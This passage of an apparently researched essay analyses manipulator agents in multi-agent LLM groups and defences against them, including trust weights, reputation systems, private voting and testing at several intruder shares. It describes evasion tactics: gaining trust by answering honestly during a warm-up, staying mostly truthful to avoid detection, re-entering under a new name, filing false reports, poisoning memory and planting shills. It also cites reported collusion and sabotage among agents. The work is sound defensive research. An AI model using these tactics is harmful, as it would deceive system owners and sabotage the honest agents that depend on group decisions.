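An extra agent that everybody ignores doesn't change the outcome, so exposure alone makes a manipulator useless but not counterproductive. Lasting identities also remove the backfire that arises in the anonymous queue. After five questions, 97% of honest agents have said N at least once, so learners know that these agents are not fixed and give their Ys full weight again.

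Overall backfire is still possible when the manipulator replaces an honest member, for instance when an outsider takes that member over. As before, one honest answer counts as one unit of evidence. When Y is the right answer, an honest member says Y 70% of the time and N 30%, so it adds an average of 0.4 units in favour of Y. A fixed-action agent adds only 0.34 units after it has already said Y three times, and 0.12 after five. From the fourth question on, the outsider would have gained more support for Y by leaving the honest member alone.

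When Y is wrong, the honest member would have taken away 0.4 units on average. Replacing that member therefore helps the outsider even if the replacement is completely discredited, because the group has lost a critic. As in the queue, backfire mainly hurts manipulators who are pushing the right answer.

### Why one debate is not enough

None of this works within a single question, because an agent that says Y in ten rounds of one debate has not given ten independent answers. If honest agents change their minds only when they hear something new, the first Y raises the probability that the agent is a manipulator from 10% to 18%, and the nine repetitions don't raise it further.

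Honest agents sometimes give way under pressure, so standing firm is slight evidence that an agent is a manipulator. But well-informed honest agents also stand firm, and a group that ignored everyone who did so would lose its best members. As an invented example, suppose 10% of agents are manipulators, 30% are honest and know the answer, and 60% are honest but unsure. When the rest of the group disagrees, the manipulators and the well-informed agents always stand firm, while the unsure ones do so 20% of the time. An agent that stands firm then has a 19% probability of being a manipulator and a 58% probability of being honest and well-informed. In a longer debate, more of the unsure agents give way, but the probability that a firm agent is a manipulator cannot exceed 25%, because there are three well-informed agents for every manipulator.

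Treating every lone dissenter as a manipulator would sometimes mean discarding the right answer. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), a study of debates between three LLM agents, 39.1% of questions ended in a two-to-one split, and the dissenter was right in 25.5% of those splits, or on about one question in ten overall. Always siding with the dissenter would be worse, so *Minority Sentinel* trains a classifier to decide from the debate record when to overturn the majority.

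A single question can reveal more if fresh evidence keeps arriving, because an honest agent's beliefs should respond to it. Shumovskaia, Kayaalp and Sayed (2024), in *Detection of Malicious Agents in Social Learning*, designed an algorithm that uses the sequence of each agent's beliefs to infer which state of the world that agent's observations reflect. The algorithm can locate malicious agents, but in their paper malice is only one reason why this state might differ between agents. An honest agent with an unusual source of information could stand out too.

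### Weighting agents by their record

Abedini and colleagues, whose experiments showed that a single stubborn agent can take over a small group, also tested a defence based on trust. The system's owner includes some questions with known answers and checks what each agent says before it hears from the others. Trust depends on these first answers, not on stubbornness, so an agent that is right and stands firm stays trusted.

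The owner turns these results into a trust weight between 0 and 1 for each agent. Agents cannot see their own weights, but every message they receive includes the sender's weight. They are instructed to rank their peers by trust and to follow the most trusted ones rather than the majority.

Abedini and colleagues tried two ways of setting the weights. In the warm-up version, agents first answer ten test questions. An agent's weight is the square of its accuracy, so 80% accuracy earns a weight of 0.64, and the weight then stays fixed. In the spot-check version, everyone starts at 0.5 and the owner checks a random fifth of the real questions. After each check,

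new error = 0.8 × old error + 0.2 × (result − trust),

new trust = trust + 0.4 × new error,

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and trust cannot leave the range from 0 to 1. If the error starts at zero, an agent that is always wrong drops from 0.5 to 0.46 after one check, to 0.12 after five and to 0 after seven. With one question in five checked, that takes about 35 questions.

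The table shows how often a learner that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one. In the last two columns, the attacker knew which questions belonged to the warm-up and answered those correctly.

| Model | No defence | Spot checks | Warm-up | Warm-up, attacker honest during it | Warm-up plus spot checks, same attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
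| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |
| Average | 22% | 12% | 7% | 73% | 22% |

The warm-up cut the average from 22% to 7% against an attacker that was wrong from the start. Spot checks helped four of the five models but made MiniMax-M2.5 more vulnerable.

The warm-up did great harm when the attacker behaved well during it. The attacker then held a high trust weight that nothing could lower, and the other agents were told to follow whoever had the highest weight. GPT-OSS-120B, the model that best resisted the attacker without a defence, became the most vulnerable.

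Abedini and colleagues conclude that their defence holds up against this attacker as long as the owner keeps updating trust, but I think their figures support a weaker conclusion. With the warm-up and spot checks combined, the average was 22%, the same as with no defence, and three of the five models did worse than they did undefended. Spot checks alone, which give the attacker no warm-up to exploit, did at least slightly better in every model. An attacker that leaves the warm-up with full trust must fail four checks before its weight drops below one half, which takes about 20 questions.

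It is unclear how much trust weights harm cooperation. Abedini and colleagues preferred them to making every learner more stubborn, which would make it harder for the group to agree. They say the defence preserves cooperation, but they report no accuracy for a defended group without an attacker. The weights probably do some harm, because ten questions are too few to judge an honest agent fairly. An agent that is right 70% of the time should get a weight of 0.49, but it has a 15% chance of getting five or fewer right and being stuck at 0.25 or less. The owner also needs known answers to a fifth of the real questions, and many groups of agents work on problems that nobody has solved.

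### Honest agents that look like manipulators

Other defences judge what agents write, so they don't need known answers. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used a language model's attention patterns to flag messages that seemed false, inconsistent, biased or otherwise untrustworthy. The system removed any agent that had more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 questions. It caught every attacker, and it removed no honest agents in runs without attackers.

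The detector flagged about 7% to 10% of honest agents' messages. He and colleagues counted these only on questions that the group answered correctly, so the rate is a poor guide to how often the detector flags an honest agent that disagrees with a mistaken group. Filtering out the flagged messages also raised the group's error rate by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points when no attacker was present.

An honest agent would almost never reach the 80% limit if the false flags fell at random, but they may fall repeatedly on the same agent. *BlindGuard* (2025), which looks for agents whose messages differ from the rest of the group's, sometimes flagged honest agents just because they set out their reasoning unusually. With one message per question, an honest agent whose style was flagged 70% of the time would have an 11% chance of removal in any given stretch of 20 questions.

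Defences that reward agreement put honest dissenters at even greater risk. In *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for shared knowledge bases, agents gain reputation when their votes match the final decision, and reputation gives their later votes more weight. This favours honest agents only if they hold most of the voting weight to begin with. An agent that is right when the majority is wrong loses reputation and has less chance of correcting the majority next time.

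Ratings from other agents have the same weakness. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) simulated a system in which agents rate one another after each interaction, including slanderers who give everyone the lowest score. The system wrongly flagged almost no honest agents while slanderers were a minority, but it flagged nearly all honest agents as slanderers approached half of the population.

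Manipulators can also turn a penalty for bad behaviour against honest agents. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let LLM agents report one another for breaking rules in populations where half the agents were bad actors. When any report was enough to remove an agent, bad actors filed false reports, and good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones in two of three simulated settings.

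Ye and Steinhardt then tried removing any agent whose report failed a check, but this punished an honest mistake as severely as deliberate abuse. In one setting, it caught the same share of bad agents as a rule based on each reporter's whole record, but removed about twice the share of good ones. None of these studies measured how often a defence penalises honest agents for holding out against a wrong majority.

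### Manipulators that are usually truthful

A record of identical answers can show that an agent's behaviour is fixed, but not that the agent is a manipulator. A manipulator that answers most questions honestly and pushes its preferred outcome only on a few will say N many times, and the first N is enough to pass the test for a fixed-action agent. Accuracy doesn't reliably expose it either. If it is capable of 90% accuracy and deliberately answers one question in ten wrongly, it will be right 81% of the time, like a slightly less capable honest agent. The defence still forces the manipulator to answer most questions honestly to keep its influence.

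In tests of *DART* (2026), a reputation system for groups of LLM agents, malicious agents that sometimes did honest work took longer to detect. One malicious agent's reputation fell from 0.50 in round 30 to 0.06 in round 32, when the system removed it. Two others, which were partly honest, lasted until rounds 41 and 50. The system removed no honest agents.

Heavier penalties for repeated offences catch more of these agents, but in the long run they also condemn honest agents that make mistakes. In the simplest of Ye and Steinhardt's reputation rules, an agent with v valid and f false reports has a reputation of

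(2 + v)/(3 + v + f).

An agent that has filed ten true and ten false reports stands at 52%, and it can keep filing both in equal numbers indefinitely without falling below 50%. The paper's most robust rule counts the first false report as k reports, the second as 2k, the third as 3k and so on. With k = 3, the same agent drops to 7%. But an honest agent that is wrong one time in ten also drops, from 73% after ten reports to 36% after a hundred. The simulations lasted 15 rounds, too short for this to matter much. A permanent system would have to give old mistakes less weight over time, which would also help a manipulator recover its standing.

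A system can evaluate an agent's current answer as well as its past. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adjusted each agent's reputation weight according to how closely its answer agreed with the others and whether a small language model rated it correct. Copies of the same model did not count as independent support. The tests used groups of ten agents, three of them malicious, and seven kinds of attack. On mathematics problems, the system was right 62.0% of the time under attack, compared with 54.4% for the best existing method.

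The gains were smaller on programming tasks against attackers that had first built a good reputation. The system beat the best existing method in five of those eight conditions, by one to three points, tied in two and lost by three points in one. Without an attack, it was 1.75 points worse on programming and two points worse on one measure of labelling emotions. Zhang and colleagues also left out discussion between the agents, so their results don't show whether a manipulator with a good reputation could still persuade the others before they answered.

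### Starting again under a new name

These records are useful only if the agent keeps its identity. In the earlier example, an agent that has said Y five times has a weight of 0.12. If it could return under a new name and learners treated it like any other agent, its weight would go back to 0.80.

Learners can respond by distrusting newcomers, but then they also distrust honest ones. Suppose a group has 90 honest agents that keep their names for 100 questions and 10 manipulators that change theirs every five. The manipulators use 200 names in total and the honest agents use 90, so 69% of new names belong to manipulators. Learners who knew this would give an honest newcomer's first Y a weight of only 0.17.

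Chard and colleagues show an agent without ratings as having no record, rather than as average, and let others decide how far to trust it. But if agents refuse to deal with anyone who lacks a good score, those they exclude get no more ratings. Their simulation used a detection score that reaches 1 when the system flags every liar and nobody else. The detection score was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random, but 0.07 when they dealt only with agents that already had a good enough score. An honest agent with an undeserved bad rating would also struggle to get new ratings, since nobody would give it the work it needs to clear its name.

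## How should multi-agent systems be built and overseen in the light of this?

Reputation helps only once an agent has a record. A system's owner can also limit a manipulator it has not identified, by deciding when agents see one another's answers and how many agents must agree.

### Collect answers before agents see one another's

Suppose five AI reviewers decide by majority whether to accept a change to a program, and the change is bad. Each honest reviewer judges a change correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. One of the five is an injected agent that always approves, and the others don't suspect it.

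If all five vote privately, the change passes when at least two of the four honest reviewers make a mistake, which happens 34.8% of the time. If all five reviewers were honest, it would pass 16.3% of the time.

Now suppose they vote in turn, and the injected agent goes first. The second reviewer wrongly approves 30% of the time. Two approvals then outweigh any later reviewer's doubts, so the change passes five votes to none. The other 70% of the time, the second reviewer finds the fault. Its finding balances the first approval, so suppose it trusts its own judgment and rejects. The change then passes only if at least two of the last three reviewers approve, which has a 21.6% chance. Overall, the change passes 45.1% of the time (30% + 70% × 21.6%).

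The result depends heavily on what reviewers do when the evidence balances.

| Voting procedure | Chance that the bad change passes |
|---|---|
| Private votes | 34.8% |
| In turn, ties follow the reviewer's own judgment | 45.1% |
| In turn, ties go to a coin toss | 74.0% |
| In turn, ties follow the previous reviewer | 100% |

The coin toss comes closest to how LLMs behaved in the cascade experiments, so the bad change could pass closer to 74% of the time than 45%. But voting in turn is not always worse. If the injected agent votes last and ties follow the reviewer's own judgment, the bad change passes only 30.4% of the time, because two early rejections persuade the remaining honest reviewers to reject. The owner can't rely on this without knowing which agent is injected.

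Experiments confirm that speaking first gives an agent more influence. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) ran four-round debates between one strong model and two copies of a weaker one, across ten model pairings. On questions where the two sides had answered differently when working alone and the debate ended with one of those answers, the strong model's answer won 79.8% of the time when it spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Accuracy differed much less, at 68.8% and 66.4%. Prompting the strong model to be less agreeable when it spoke last recovered about ten points of its influence. A manipulator told never to give way would presumably gain influence in the same way.

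The advantage of speaking first may fade in a long discussion. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), speaking order shifted agents' attitudes in the early rounds, but the effect had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks.

Private voting alone would give up the benefits of discussion. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, debates in either order were more accurate than the strong model working alone (62.3%). A reasonable compromise is to record private answers, let the agents discuss them, and check any case where discussion overturns the original majority. The owner should also shuffle the answers before showing them, since Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which views later in a list had more influence.

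Private votes also make a group's answer more repeatable. When Hashemi and colleagues hid the recommendation counts in their song experiment, two random halves of the same population recommended almost the same songs. But private voting can't make errors independent. Five copies of one model may all miss the same fault, and their majority vote is then no better than a single reviewer's.

### Should agents know how many peers may be compromised?

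An honest warning can make manipulators backfire, but it can also make the learners less accurate. The next table shows the percentage of learners who settle on the right choice in Poojary and Berry's queue when they believe whatever share of manipulators the owner tells them. Signals are 70% accurate, and good and bad items are equally common.

| Share the learners are told | No manipulators | 10% manipulators | 50% manipulators |
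|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 81.2% | 59.7% |
| 10% | 80.6% | 78.7% | 63.1% |
| 50% | 68.7% | 71.8% | 75.6% |

A 10% warning lowers accuracy even when it is true, and it adds only about three points if half the arrivals turn out to be manipulators. A 50% warning adds 16 points if it is true and costs 16 if there are no manipulators, when learners do slightly worse than they would alone. An owner choosing between that warning and silence should therefore give it only if an attack on that scale is about as likely as no attack. (These figures assume learners who start out exactly undecided. With a slight lean towards buying, a small warning would help.)

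Suspicion also makes it harder for LLM agents to agree. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to settle on one of the numbers that members had first proposed. None of the agents was malicious. Groups running on the larger of two models succeeded 75.4% of the time without a warning, but 59.1% when the prompt mentioned that some peers might be malicious. The warned groups also took about twice as long. The unwarned agents were told that everyone was honest, which may account for some of the difference.

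When Berdoz and colleagues added real saboteurs to groups of eight honest agents, the groups usually failed to agree, and they rarely agreed on an invalid number. The saboteurs had been told to prevent agreement, so they usually succeeded. A manipulator pushing a particular number might have done better or worse.

Any figure in a warning about compromised agents can also go out of date. Classical fault-tolerance methods assume a fixed, known number of faulty computers. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the share of compromised agents can change while a system is running, for example when one agent infects others.

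The owner can account for possible manipulation in the voting rule instead of warning the agents. If the five reviewers vote privately, the owner can require four approvals instead of three.

| Injected agents among the five | Bad change passes, three needed | Good change passes, three needed | Bad change passes, four needed | Good change passes, four needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.3% | 83.7% | 3.1% | 52.8% |
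| 1 | 34.8% | 91.6% | 8.4% | 65.2% |
| 2 | 65.7% | 97.3% | 21.6% | 78.4% |

With one injected agent and equally many good and bad changes, both rules are right 78.4% of the time. The stricter rule suits decisions where accepting a bad change is worse than rejecting a good one. If the owner's suspicion is unfounded, however, it blocks nearly half of the good changes. It also helps an injected agent that always rejects.

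### Making agents harder to sway

An owner might instead instruct agents to stand firm. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured the drawbacks of such instructions. They had 23 open models answer questions alone and then again after seeing several scripted peers give the same answer. Resistance is the share of right answers a model keeps when the peers are wrong, and receptivity is the share of wrong answers it corrects when the peers are right.

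The table gives the average changes, in percentage points, on a broad multiple-choice test.

| Method | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Reasoning first | +2.6 | +2.2 |

The first five methods ask for an immediate answer. On each of three tests, their averages and the average with no intervention lie close to a downward-sloping line. That is only six points per test, but the same trade-off appeared within 22 of the 23 models on one test and within all 23 on the other two. Hussain and Nielbo designed Anchored Reconsideration to avoid this trade-off by telling the model to change its answer only for a reason it could name. It failed because a model that can't check its peers' answers can't tell which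 peers are right.

Such an instruction helps only if the peers are wrong often enough. Suppose a model answers 75% of questions correctly on its own, and its peers are always unanimous. With the figures above, Reflection raises accuracy only if the peers are wrong on more than about 39% of questions. Few owners would keep using a group that is wrong that often, so the instruction makes more sense as a response to a suspected attack than as a permanent setting.

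Reasoning before answering raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 on subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can work out the answer. On subjects that depend on recalling facts, neither changed much. Hussain and Nielbo therefore advise having agents work out an answer before they see their peers' answers, wherever the task allows it. They did not test that order, because the models in their experiment saw the peers' answers first. They also expect searches and other tools to help where reasoning can't, but have not tested this. Qu and colleagues similarly recommend checking peers' answers rather than just counting them.

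Adding an agent to disagree helps mainly when that agent is right. When one peer in an otherwise wrong group gave the right answer, models gave up 15.3% of their right answers instead of 22.8%. The Devil's Advocate method, which adds a peer with a different wrong answer, barely helped. Peers who claimed to be certain were less persuasive than peers who simply stated their answer (18.6% against 22.8%), so a manipulator can weaken its case by insisting, though it still does harm.

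### Choosing the size, the models and the network

Adding honest agents dilutes a single manipulator's influence but makes agreement harder. Berdoz and colleagues found that the success rate of groups without saboteurs fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen, averaged over both models and both prompts.

Mixing models can improve a group's answers, but each added model could also let an attacker in. Nilayam and colleagues calculated the probability of hostility above which adding a peer does more harm than good. They measured harm as the share of answer changes that ended in a wrong answer. Using the agents' final accuracy instead gives quite different thresholds.

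| Existing agents and problems | Limit based on harmful changes | Limit based on final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard mathematics | 98% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 88% | 96% |
| Llama with 1 billion parameters, school arithmetic | 76% | 34% |

The first measure, the share of answer changes that are harmful, ignores how often agents change their answers. The larger Llama agents changed their answers 44% of the time after the first round when facing a hostile peer from another model family, compared with 12% among copies of themselves. About nine in ten changes were harmful in both cases, so this measure greatly understates the damage the hostile peer did. Final accuracy is a better guide for owners, and it still supports mixing models when a hostile peer is unlikely, but weak agents leave much less room for error.

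A stubborn agent does the most damage when it passes on everybody's messages, so the owner should give that job only to an agent they can check or to a simple program that forwards messages unchanged.

### Testing more than one number of intruders

Testing agents one at a time can miss these problems. De Marzo and colleagues note that agents in a group stuck on the wrong opinion can still give acceptable answers when questioned alone. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in groups of Claude agents, and suggests that quirks that are harmless in individual agents might combine to cause harm in a group.

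Testing a group with only one share of manipulators can also mislead. In Poojary and Berry's queue with 70% accurate signals, a bad item succeeds 36.0% of the time when 31% of agents are manipulators, but 23.4% of the time when one third are. Testing only the larger share would therefore underestimate the danger from slightly fewer manipulators. Someone who tested only a 1% share would see manipulation backfire overall and might wrongly conclude that it always fails.

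A better test would start with no injected agents and increase their number up to the most an attacker could plausibly place. At each step, the tester would run separate groups of learners who get no warning, are told the true share of injected agents, or are told a wrong share. If the attack's success rises steadily in the unwarned groups but drops at some shares in the groups told the truth, the learners' suspicion is probably the cause. If it drops in both, the cause is more likely something mechanical, such as learners ignoring opinions far from their own.

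Each run should use a fresh group, since the effects of an earlier attack can persist. The tester should count wrong answers that became right as well as right ones that became wrong, and should include groups of the same total size without manipulators as a comparison. The tester should also vary the injected agents' position and speaking order.

Such a test would take 4,800 groups to cover ten shares and three kinds of warning, with 160 groups per condition, roughly the number needed to detect the drop between 31% and 32%. A tester could begin with widely spaced shares and fill in the gaps where results change quickly, but might miss a narrow drop. Small shares deserve attention in big teams. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents with a shared database, where a 1% share would be ten agents.

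For security, the most important result is the highest success rate at any share the attacker can reach, because an attacker who learns that 32% works badly can use 31% instead.

### Recovering after an intrusion

Removing the intruders may not be enough, because conformity can keep a group where they pushed it, as in the earlier example of 50 learners with a slight bias towards opinion A.

A fresh private vote can break this hold. If agents who see no other opinions answer as they would when the others are evenly split, each picks A about 60% of the time, so on average 30 of the 50 choose it. The group would return to B only if more than about 60% chose B, which would happen less than 1% of the time. Once the agents see the new votes, conformity favours A.

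This calculation assumes that agents have no memory. If agents keep notes or work from a shared record, the owner must also remove what the intruders wrote and whatever honest agents built on it. OWASP (2025), an organisation that publishes software-security guidance, reports cases where false entries in an agent's memory changed its behaviour long after the attack.

The simplest remedy is to restore a copy saved before the intrusion, but this requires knowing when the intrusion began, and it also discards honest work. The group then has to vote again on decisions it made after the copy was saved. Some of those, such as payments, may be irreversible.

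### What security agencies recommend

The most detailed official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies warn that a single compromised agent can spread false information and exploit how agents trust one another and reach consensus.

They recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic identity and admitting only agents on a trusted register. This makes it harder for an attacker to add agents or return under a new name, but it can't stop the attacker from taking over a registered agent. For that case they advise lowering an agent's trust score when it behaves unusually, keeping agents with different functions apart, and saving earlier versions so the owner can restore one that worked. They also suggest red-team exercises involving several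 agents at once, in which testers play the attacker.

The agencies recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that high-stakes actions also require a human's approval. They don't specify whether the agents should vote privately or how many must agree. In the example of the five reviewers, the chance of accepting a bad change ranges from 8.4% to 100% depending on those choices, with the same injected agent present each time. For now, the agencies advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information.

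### Is backfire any use as a defence?

The owner of a multi-agent system should not rely on manipulation to backfire. An attacker can avoid overall backfire by adding more agents or hiding the ones it has, and no experiment with LLM agents has yet clearly shown the effect. Even when manipulation does backfire, the owner may be worse off, because the suspicion that causes the backfire also makes learners reject good items.

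The effect is still worth studying, partly because attackers could use it deliberately. Someone who wants a good change rejected could plant a few obvious shills in favour of it, so that honest approvals count for less. An owner who discovers them should not assume that whoever planted them wanted the change to pass.

The owner's safeguards can lose influence in the same way. A safety reviewer that rejects everything is also a fixed-action agent, and other agents that know this will ignore its rejections. It will have more influence if it approves what is safe, or if it supports each rejection with evidence the others can check.
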